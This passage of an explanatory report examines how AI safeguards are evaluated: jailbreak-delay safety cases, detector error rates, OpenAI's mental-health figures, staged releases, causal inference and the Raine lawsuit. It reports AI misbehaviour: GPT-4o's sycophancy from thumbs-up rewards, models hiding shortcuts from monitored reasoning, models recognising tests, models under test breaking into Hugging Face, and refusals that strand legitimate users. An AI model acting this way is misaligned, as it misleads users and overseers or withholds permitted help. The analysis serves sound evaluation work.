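| 4 months | 10 | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.6** | **4.6** | **1.0** |

The model adds 4.0 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.4 with them. If each success does $10 million of damage, the added damage is $40 million a year without safeguards and $4 million with them. A developer with a limit of $10 million in added damage a year could release the model only with its safeguards.

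This conclusion depends heavily on how patient the attackers are. If 50 of them kept going for four months and only 30 gave up after one, the protected model would add 1.2 successes, or $12 million, and exceed the limit, even though the red team's results would be the same.

The developer also has to consider what happens if someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards. Harm would rise gradually, since attackers would still need time to finish what they were attempting. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure and found that, with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit. They assume that the developer can fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so the response would be fast enough.

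In the invented example, the longest attempts last four months. If the annual rate of added harm climbed steadily from $4 million to $40 million over that time, it would pass $10 million after about 20 days. The developer would have to notice and correct the failure before then, which is why Clymer and colleagues want red teams to keep testing the safeguards after launch.

### The assumptions that carry the result

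The estimate is only as good as its assumptions, and these seem the most important:

- **The requests are representative.** If the experts leave out a kind of help that attackers want, the red team won't test it.
- **The red team is at least as capable as the attackers.** Clymer and colleagues would pay red teamers for success and exclude anyone with shares in the company. If real attackers are more skilled, the measured delay is too long.
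- **Lone novices are the only serious concern.** The calculation leaves out organised groups and insiders, so the developer needs other evidence that the model adds little to the risk from them.
- **The number of attempts stays fixed.** In practice, news of a capable model or a published jailbreak might encourage more people to try.
- **Attackers keep using the protected model in the same way.** They make the same requests in the same order and simply take longer.
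- **The system behaves the same in tests and in use.** This is harder to take for granted now that models increasingly recognise tests.

Assuming that attackers keep using the protected model can make the risk look too low. Under the formula, a very long delay can push an attacker's estimated chance of success below what it would be without AI. A sensible attacker would abandon the protected model long before that and use a search engine or another company's model. A developer should therefore never let *p*<sub>S</sub> fall below the attacker's chance of success with the best alternative.

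The example safety case supports many of these assumptions with expert judgement alone. Uplift trials could replace some of that judgement. The laboratory trial, for instance, provides one point on the curve without AI and one on the curve for a nearly unprotected model, both after eight weeks of part-time work. But with only four and five completions, those points are so uncertain that the range of possible risk estimates would remain wide. No trial of volunteers can show how many people will attempt an attack or how long they will persist.

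Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think, with good reason, that an uncertain model is generally better than none. A developer that releases an AI system without one is still guessing at the same quantities, and writing the guesses down lets other people challenge them. The method is much less suitable for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, because the safeguards would barely delay them and the developer would have no time to respond.

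The calculation also leaves out losses to legitimate users. A safeguard that blocked every request would reduce the added risk to zero and pass, even if it left thousands of defenders without help. To choose between two safeguards that both meet the limit, a developer would need to estimate those losses, either from a trial with legitimate tasks or from what customers do after launch.

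## What can be measured once a system is in use?

After launch, a developer can see what customers ask and how long they keep trying, but good evidence from real use is hard to collect. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because developers change their products quickly.

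Developers and outside researchers can use five main methods:

| Method | What it can show | What stays outside the provider's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling real traffic | How often something happens, and how the system responds | What people do after they close the chat |
| Staged release | Faults that affect the first users | Harm to people who don't use the product, and harm that nobody reports |
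| Randomised comparison of two versions | How the version changes recorded behaviour | Effects that nobody records, such as changes in health |
| User follow-up | People's own accounts of what happened next | The experiences of people who don't reply |
| Field testing | How the whole product works in realistic conditions | How ordinary users fare in the same situation |

Anthropic's fallback counts for Fable 5, for example, record each switch to another model but not what the user did with the weaker answer.

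Conversations about mental health are a hard test for all five methods because they are rare and private, and a bad answer can do serious harm. OpenAI has published more figures about them than most companies have about any safeguard.

### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, contains these estimates:

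| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, and the two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

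These small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If 0.15% of them had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a company needs an automated detector to find the relevant ones. The detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of relevant conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate therefore combines correct flags with false alarms:

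flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.7%. The true rate of relevant conversations is then (0.5% − 0.3%) / (80% − 0.3%), or about 0.25%. The detector misses a fifth of the relevant conversations, but about 60% of its flags are false, so the flagged rate is still twice the true rate.

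The estimate depends heavily on specificity. With the same flagged rate and sensitivity, it changes as follows:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.50% | 20% |
| 99.8% | 0.38% | 40% |
| 99.7% | 0.25% | 60% |
| 99.6% | 0.13% | 80% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 100% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Changing it to 70% or 90% would move the estimate only to 0.29% or 0.22%.

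To measure a detector's specificity, people have to read conversations and decide which are relevant. They would need to check about 12,000 irrelevant conversations to estimate a specificity of 99.7% to within 0.1 percentage points, and even then the true rate could be anywhere from 0.13% to 0.38%. Sensitivity is also hard to measure because, in this example, the detector missed only about one case in every 2,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged conversations to find ten missed cases.

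Reading users' messages intrudes on their privacy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. The reading also takes a lot of work. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the tiny group that reviews millions of ChatGPT messages can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

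OpenAI acknowledges that its detectors raise false alarms, but in its announcement it doesn't report their sensitivity or specificity, or whether it corrected the estimates for errors. This omission matters most for the smallest figure, because a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no user had psychosis or mania. OpenAI calls the numbers its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially.

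Changes over time can be easier to measure than levels, because a steady rate of false alarms affects both measurements equally. Suppose the flagged rate in the example falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The raw rate has dropped by a fifth, but the corrected rate has halved, from about 0.25% to 0.13%. This comparison is valid only if the detector and the mix of other conversations stay the same. OpenAI expects its tools to change and says future measurements may not be directly comparable.

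### Did the answers get better?

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's. OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways:

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians | Failures on an automated test, before and after |
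|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 73% → 8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 23% → 9% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 3% |

The first and last columns compare the update with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, on deliberately difficult conversations.

All three methods showed an improvement, so the answers probably did get closer to what OpenAI wanted. The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If that figure and the later 65% applied to the same conversations, the updated model would give about 74% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians found a fall of only 39% to 52%. Their conversations were probably harder, but the automated graders may also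 have accepted answers that a clinician would reject. OpenAI used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance, so a model could learn to meet the guidelines without improving as much by a psychiatrist's standards.

The clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated test's score of 92% for the first subject therefore measures how often the answers followed OpenAI's guidelines, and doesn't show that any given expert would be satisfied with 92% of them.

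The percentage falls also don't show how common bad answers were before the update. Suppose 500 in every million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If the model originally answered 10% of them badly, a 65% fall would cut the number of bad answers from 50 to about 18 per million messages. If it answered only 1% badly, the same percentage fall would cut the number from 5 to about 2.

The new model may not account for all of the fall measured in real traffic. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models. Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT announcing in late September that the company had started testing this last measure, which can switch models in the middle of a chat. It doesn't matter to a user in distress which change helped, but a developer needs to know when deciding which changes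 to keep.

The newsletter Platformer welcomed the October figures and hoped that OpenAI would publish an update within six months or a year showing whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) has newer figures but no new estimate of prevalence. It describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to a later one. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, they improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

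These gains are also hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that the success rate rose from 40% to 60%, which leaves the model failing two times in five, or from 66% to 99%, which leaves it failing one time in a hundred. The tests also don't show how often ChatGPT now fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI built them to imitate high-risk situations.

### Staged releases and randomised comparisons

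A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages, first to a small share of users and then to more if nothing goes wrong. This works well for common faults. But if a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, a first stage with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. The stage would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance, and the developer would still have to recognise the case. Harm that builds up over months may appear only after everyone has the update.

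A staged release is more informative if the developer chooses the first users at random and compares them with everyone else, which technology companies call an A/B test. Other changes to the product, or a frightening news story, should affect both groups about equally, so any gap larger than chance would produce comes from the difference in version. OpenAI could have used such a test to separate the effect of its new model from the effect of switching models mid-chat.

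Without a comparison group, even a measurement of real behaviour can mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. The company presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but some of these teenagers would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could estimate how many by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of the teenagers who would otherwise see it. If 48% stopped with the reminder and 40% stopped without it, the reminder would account for only 8 percentage points.

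Random assignment can't correct for a badly chosen outcome, however. OpenAI learned this from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

The trouble began in training, when OpenAI added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

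OpenAI then tested the update. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, this included automated tests of ability, safety tests in high-risk subjects, hands-on trials by experts, and A/B tests that measured how long people used the model and whether they gave it a thumbs-up. OpenAI says that the automated tests generally looked good and that the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before deployment specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. FXStreet (2025) reports that OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

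The A/B test may well have measured users' preferences correctly, since many people enjoy flattery, but it was a mistake to treat those preferences as evidence that the model was good for them. The test was also less independent than it looked. Training had rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up, which the test then measured, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked.

OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Someone might be happy with a single flattering answer but worse off after a month of them. A short A/B test would not detect that later harm, even with a better questionnaire.

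Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the experts' impressions. He is right about this case, but a company that stopped every launch because a few testers felt uneasy would rarely launch anything. A more practical rule would be to delay the launch until someone has measured the behavior that worries the testers. OpenAI's testers could have given the new model bad business plans and counted how often it praised them.

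Even a good measurement can stop working once developers train a model against it. For example, if they penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to take them without mentioning them. The number of mentioned shortcuts would then fall even if the model took just as many.

### What happened to the person?

OpenAI's mental health figures describe ChatGPT's answers. Better answers may well help people, but the figures don't measure whether anyone felt less distressed, called a friend or survived a crisis.

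The same answer can affect people very differently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. A disabled user avoided crisis lines because one had checked her location and because a call can bring the police to someone's door. She also found suggestions such as taking a walk outside distressing. A grader would probably approve of a referral to a crisis line in both conversations.

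Other people described reactions that a company wouldn't see. One said that she turned to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused her requests. If many people in distress did the same, OpenAI would find signs of distress in a smaller share of ChatGPT conversations, even if nobody felt better. A therapist described a similar problem. After she reported that clients were at risk of suicide, some of them said they would no longer tell her anything. A user who learns which words trigger a refusal might also hide the signs that the detector looks for.

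The wording of refusals mattered too. Some people felt ashamed when ChatGPT flatly refused, but the disabled user came to prefer flat refusals to gentle changes of subject, because at least she knew what was happening. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care. They worried that users might feel abandoned, but they considered unpredictable advice from a chatbot during a crisis a greater risk.

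In the survey, participants rated the likely effects of refusals on a seven-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful". The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07, close to neutral, for the longer term. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, not measurements of health, but they suggest that asking people immediately after a refusal how they feel could overstate its harm.

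Tang and colleagues' study can't show how common these reactions are. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal, only six took part in the interviews, and the scenarios came from online reports that were mostly negative. The survey took place in August 2025, before OpenAI's update, so it did not cover the improved answers. The study does identify outcomes that a larger study should measure, such as whether people contacted someone, moved to another chatbot or stopped looking for help.

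The most direct way to measure those outcomes is to follow up with users. A company could in principle randomly assign people to two versions of its safeguards, ask for permission to contact them, and send a questionnaire after a week and again after a month. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have already run a randomised study of chatbots' psychological and social effects, which the forum post on sycophancy links to. That study predates the October update, so it didn't measure the update's effects.

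Even a company with a billion users would struggle to get a precise answer. Suppose each version goes to a million people, the detector flags 0.15% of them for suicidal planning, and a tenth of those agree to take part. That leaves 150 people in each group. If 20% of the people with the old version contacted a friend or professional, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the new version raised that share to about 34%. False alarms would make an improvement even harder to detect. If 60% of the participants were never in crisis and the new version did nothing for them, a 14-point rise overall would require a rise of about 35 points among the other 40%.

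People in the worst condition may be the least likely to answer a questionnaire. If the better version keeps more of them in the study, it could look worse, because their low scores would lower its average. The company would have to report how many people dropped out of each group and, where possible, find out why.

Experiments also raise an ethical problem, since few people would want to give a suicidal person an answer they believe to be worse. To avoid this, a company could compare two versions that experts consider equally good. Or, if it already planned to release an improvement gradually, it could choose at random who gets it first. Everyone would then receive the better version within a few weeks, but the study could measure only short-term effects.

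### Testing the product in the field

In field testing, people use the whole product much as they would in ordinary life while researchers record what happens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, announced in 2024. ARIA has three levels: tests of the model, red-teaming, and field tests. Field tests can reveal problems that depend on how people respond to an answer, such as misunderstanding it or trusting it too much. But participants know they are in a study and may not bring their most private problems to it.

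Outsiders can also test a product already on sale, without the company's help. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, did this in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. It tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers on 18 August. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

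Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should. Alerts to parents did worse. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, without triggering an alert. Testers on other accounts continued for up to an hour with the same result. More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts, and only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any.

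OpenAI replied that the tests didn't accurately reflect how its protections work. It said a link between a parent's and a teenager's account can take hours to become fully active, so most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert.

The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Its results don't establish this. Unlike the other accounts, those that produced alerts probably had a long history of sensitive conversations and had also existed for weeks, so either could explain the alerts. A better test would link new accounts to parents, use them only for harmless chats for several weeks, and then start an alarming conversation. If an alert arrived, a delay before alerts become active would be a more likely explanation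 than a history of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI's objection also matters less to a parent than to an engineer, because a parent who links an account out of worry might need an alert that same evening. But most linked accounts are more than a few hours old, so a test of new accounts may greatly overstate how often alerts fail. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how long activation takes and how often alerts go out afterwards. Its logs can't show whether a parent saw an alert in time or what they did about it, so someone would have to ask the families.

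OpenAI tries to identify teenagers who have registered as adults, but in the field test the institute's adult-registered accounts never switched to the teen mode, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13. In a report on teenagers published on the same day as the institute's assessment, OpenAI says that they use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. If those figures cover only the users OpenAI recognises as teenagers, they leave out those who lied about their age and went undetected, who may use ChatGPT quite differently.

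## Can a harm be traced to an intervention?

If OpenAI followed up with every family and found that fewer teenagers had come to harm since it launched its teen mode, it still wouldn't know whether the teen mode was the reason. The number might have fallen anyway, because of better help at school or an unrelated change to the model. To credit the teen mode, OpenAI would need to know what would have happened to the same teenagers, over the same weeks, without it.

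### Two outcomes, only one of them observed

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. For each person, let *Y*(1) be 1 if the person comes to harm with a safeguard in place and 0 if not, and let *Y*(0) be the same thing without the safeguard. The safeguard's effect on that person is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

A value of −1 means the safeguard prevented a harm, +1 means it caused one, and 0 means it made no difference. Nobody can calculate the value for a real person, because each person either had the safeguard or didn't, and nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise.

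Here is an invented population of 100,000 users, with both outcomes visible:

| Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Effect | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Harmed | None | 20 |
| Harmed | Unharmed | Prevented a harm | 30 |
| Unharmed | Harmed | Caused a harm | 10 |
| Unharmed | Unharmed | None | 99,940 |

Suppose a safeguard prevents 30 harms but causes 10 others, so that 30 people are harmed with it and 50 without it. A large randomised comparison could detect the net reduction of 20, because random assignment makes each group a good estimate of what would have happened to the other. But the result would be the same if the safeguard had prevented 20 harms and caused none. And nobody could tell from the outcomes alone which 10 of the 30 people harmed with the safeguard on would have been fine without it.

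When a safeguard blocks both attackers and defenders, a net figure of the safeguard's effect can hide the defenders' losses. Reporting results separately for security staff and other users would reveal some of those losses.

### How much data a rare harm needs

Even the average effect is hard to measure when harm is rare. Let *p*₀ be the rate of harm without a safeguard and *p*₁ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

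*n* = 7.85 (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

conversations. The 7.85 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection.

If a safeguard halves the rate from one harm per million conversations to half a harm per million, *n* is about 47 million. The two groups together would have 94 million conversations and only about 70 harms. Smaller improvements need far more data:

| Fall from one harm per million | Conversations needed in each group |
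|---|---|
| 90% | about 11 million |
| 50% | about 47 million |
| 25% | about 220 million |
| 10% | about 1.5 billion |

These figures assume that conversations are independent and that the company records every harm without error. But one person in crisis may have hundreds of conversations, so a company should assign users, rather than single conversations, to groups. The 47 million conversations then provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. If the company records only half of the harms, each group must be twice as large.

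False alarms increase the required sample size even more. A detector that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless conversations adds ten false cases per million to each group, which raises the requirement from 47 million to about 675 million conversations per group. Correcting the estimated prevalence for false alarms removes the bias but not this extra noise.

A company that sees no harm at all cannot take that as proof of success. If no harm occurs in *n* independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. So a pilot with a million conversations and no harm is compatible with a rate of three harms per million, three times the starting rate in the example. Ruling out a rate above half a harm per million would take about six million conversations without a single case. That is far fewer than 47 million,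 but if the true rate were half a harm per million, six million conversations would probably contain about three cases, and the company would have to count cases instead of relying on their absence.

Very few organisations have this much data. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so if each had one conversation a week, OpenAI could fill both groups with about a tenth of a week's traffic. A company with 100,000 conversations a day would need more than two and a half years. Academics and regulators usually have no such traffic unless a company shares it. The smaller company would face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". It could act early and risk entrenching a measure that doesn't work, or wait and leave people exposed.

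A company needs less data if it measures something more common than harm, such as unsafe answers. If a model gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 conversations, about 470,000 conversations per group are enough to detect a halving of that rate. But a drop in unsafe answers is only evidence of reduced harm if fewer unsafe answers lead to less harm, and establishing that requires data on harm.

### Changes that overlap and groups that mix

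Companies rarely change one thing at a time, as OpenAI's update for people in distress showed. Suppose scammers carry out 100 frauds a week with a chatbot's help. New safety training or a new filter would each reduce this to 50 alone, but the two together would reduce it only to 40, because they mostly stop the same frauds. If the company introduces the training first, the training seems to prevent 50 frauds and the filter 10. If it introduces the filter first, the filter seems to prevent 50 and the training 10, so there is no correct way to divide the 60 prevented frauds between them.

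The company could learn all four numbers by randomising each change separately, which creates four groups: neither change, training only, filter only, and both. Often no single company can do this. Neumann and Singh describe a customer service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds filters and its own information. Each can usually see and control only its own part. The bank that runs the chatbot may notice fewer complaints in March without knowing that the supplier updated the model in February.

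Attackers adapt, so a safeguard's effect depends on when someone measures it. A filter might stop 80% of attacks in its first week and 20% three months later, after a workaround has spread. Attackers can also undermine an experiment that gives some accounts a strict version of the filter and others a lenient one, by opening new accounts until one gets the lenient version.

Comparing two groups normally assumes that treating one doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call it interference when this assumption fails. Suppose a company splits its accounts into two halves, each of which would otherwise have 100 frauds a week, and puts a filter on one half. The filter blocks 60 frauds, but 40 of the blocked scammers switch to accounts in the other half and succeed there. The company sees 40 frauds in the filtered half and 140 in the other, so the filter appears to cut fraud by 71%. Total fraud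 has fallen only from 200 to 180, or 10%.

Neither percentage predicts what would happen if every account had the filter. Scammers would then have no unfiltered accounts to switch to, but some would move to another company's chatbot, and their later frauds would not appear in the data.

Interference can also hide a benefit. If scammers hear about the filter and abandon the whole product, fraud falls in both halves, and comparing them makes the filter seem to have done little. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits and have found it around some crime prevention projects.

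Assigning whole countries or organisations to each version, instead of individual accounts, makes it harder for people to cross from one group to the other. But the company then has perhaps 40 countries to compare instead of 40 million accounts, and ordinary differences between countries could easily hide the effect.

Some harms never appear in the logs under any design. Whether a user dies, recovers or cancels a subscription, the company sees only an inactive account. A victim of fraud may never have used the product. The company could try to match its accounts to death records or banks' fraud reports, but it would need legal permission and have to share or obtain extremely private information.

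### Designs that can help

Researchers have several ways to estimate the missing outcome. Each works only if a particular assumption holds:

| Design | What researchers compare | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised release | Users who get the safeguard by chance and users who don't have it yet | The groups don't affect each other, and the company records harm equally well in both |
| Difference-in-differences | The change over time where the safeguard applies and the change where it doesn't | Without the safeguard, both would have changed by the same amount |
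| Synthetic control | A place with the safeguard and a weighted mix of places without it | The mix would have kept matching the place if the safeguard had never arrived |
| Comparison across products | Harm rates on products with different safeguards | The users and uses are alike, after any adjustments |
| Case tracing | One real sequence of events and a reconstruction of how it would have gone otherwise | Investigators can tell what would have followed from a different step |

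Randomised release is the strongest design where a company can use it, but it's easy to overlook that harms must be recorded equally well in the groups with and without the intervention. If distressed users learn to avoid the words that trigger a new safeguard, recorded cases will fall in the group that has it, even if just as many people come to harm.

The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a company adds a safeguard in Canada but not in Australia, and reported harms per million users fall from 50 to 35 in Canada and from 40 to 34 in Australia. If harms would have fallen by the same number in both countries without the safeguard, its estimated effect is Canada's fall of 15 minus Australia's fall of 6, or 9 per million. If they would have fallen by the same percentage, Canada would have reached 42.5 without the safeguard, and the estimated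 effect is only 7.5. A celebrity's death that made news only in Canada could bias either estimate by changing the number of reported harms there.

If no single country resembles Canada, researchers can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of countries, perhaps 60% Australia and 40% Ireland, that matches Canada's record before the change. Choosing good weights requires a long and fairly stable record, which AI products seldom provide. Anthropic, for example, changed Fable 5's safeguards repeatedly within three months. The method also requires unaffected countries, and there are none when a company releases a change worldwide on one day.

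Researchers can compare products without the companies' cooperation, but the products' users differ a great deal. ChatGPT, for example, seems to have far more teenage users than Claude. If it also had many more teenage victims, that alone would be very weak evidence about which company had better safeguards.

Case tracing can be convincing without statistics when each step follows almost mechanically from the one before. For example, if OpenAI had permanently stopped the ExploitGym test after its warning on 27 June, the break-in at Hugging Face would very probably not have happened, because the models that broke in were taking that test.

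Reconstructing how a harm happened is much harder when the deciding step is a person's state of mind. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports on Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family is suing OpenAI over his death by suicide. His father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his sessions with ChatGPT, and believes the conversations convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The logs are good evidence of what Mathias read, but what he would have done without those conversations has to be inferred from everything else known about his life.

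Investigators also choose cases because something went wrong, so even a perfect reconstruction of ten disasters wouldn't show how many others the same safeguard had prevented.

### What incident reports can count

Incident databases collect such cases in larger numbers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that voluntary projects such as the AI Incident Database lack the necessary authority and coverage. Lawmakers have started to require reports, but reports alone will not show whether safeguards work.

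The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine, to report serious incidents such as deaths to national authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a similar duty, which is already in force. A provider of a high-risk system has to report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must therefore judge causation before the incident enters the record. If it wrongly decides that its product played no part, the authorities may never hear about the case.

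California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a narrower set of events. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. Developers would not normally have to report a single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

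Interpreting reports of harm also requires knowing how much the product was used. Suppose a product has 20 reported incidents in 100 million conversations one year and 40 in 400 million the next. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has halved. If news coverage has also made people twice as likely to report an incident, the true rate has fallen by three quarters. Someone who saw only the number of reports would conclude that the product was getting more dangerous.

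The EU AI Act partly fixes this by also requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their systems perform in use, but it doesn't require them to publish the data. No reporting system can include the harms that a safeguard prevented, because a person who would otherwise have been hurt has nothing to report.

Incident reports are much more useful for discovering unexpected kinds of harm. Three similar reports in a week could justify an urgent investigation even if nobody knew how common the harm was.

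### One death in court

Courts have to decide whether a product caused a particular harm, without waiting for data from 94 million conversations. *Raine v. OpenAI* shows how different that question is from a statistical one.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations, and that its monitoring repeatedly flagged Adam's messages but no one acted. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

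OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says that he told ChatGPT he had reached out to people around him and been ignored, that he got information about suicide from other sources, including another AI platform, and that he broke ChatGPT's terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and blames Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work (Claims Journal, 2025).

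The 100 referrals don't establish what happened as a result. They support OpenAI's claim that it warned Adam, but they could equally support his parents' case, since a system that detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation had many chances to do something else.

In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct, or a defect in its product, was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. It needn't be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the case by themselves. But conduct usually doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Courts have also often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the legal link to what others did earlier, although there are exceptions.

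The court therefore has to consider what would have happened if ChatGPT had behaved differently, and its answer may depend on which change it imagines. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) reports that the Raines want the court to order OpenAI to check users' ages, refuse questions about methods of self-harm and warn users about psychological dependency. An age check might have kept Adam off the adult product, or he might have got round it. A refusal might have sent him to one of the other sources that OpenAI mentions. If ChatGPT had ended the conversations, he might have turned to his parents or to another chatbot. This is the same displacement problem as with a blocked scammer, but here a jury would have to judge it for one boy.

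### A cause in one case and an effect across many

Statistics about other users could help a court, but they can't replace this judgement. Let *R* be the risk of a harm with a product divided by the risk without it. If the product never prevents the harm, the share of harmed users whose harm it caused is roughly

(*R* − 1) / *R*.

Suppose that, among 100,000 people in crisis, 10 would die within a year without a chatbot and 15 die with it. *R* is 1.5, and the chatbot caused five of the 15 deaths. A family with no other evidence could show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused their relative's death, which isn't "more likely than not", so all 15 families would lose. If 30 people died instead, *R* would be 3 and the chatbot would have caused 20 of the 30 deaths. All 30 families would then win on the statistics alone, including the 10 whose relatives would have died anyway. Some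 American courts have therefore treated a doubling of risk as the point at which statistics alone could prove causation.

Families usually have other evidence, especially the conversations, which could make the chatbot's role much more or much less likely than one would estimate from the average. So a weak statistical effect doesn't necessarily defeat a strong individual case. Suppose the chatbot talks eight of the original 10 people out of suicide but leads five others to it. Deaths fall from 10 to 7. The company could truthfully say that its product saves lives overall, but the families of those five could still have valid claims.

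A verdict for the Raines wouldn't show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate, because the court will have examined only one of its many users. It would show even less about whether OpenAI's later safeguards lower that rate.

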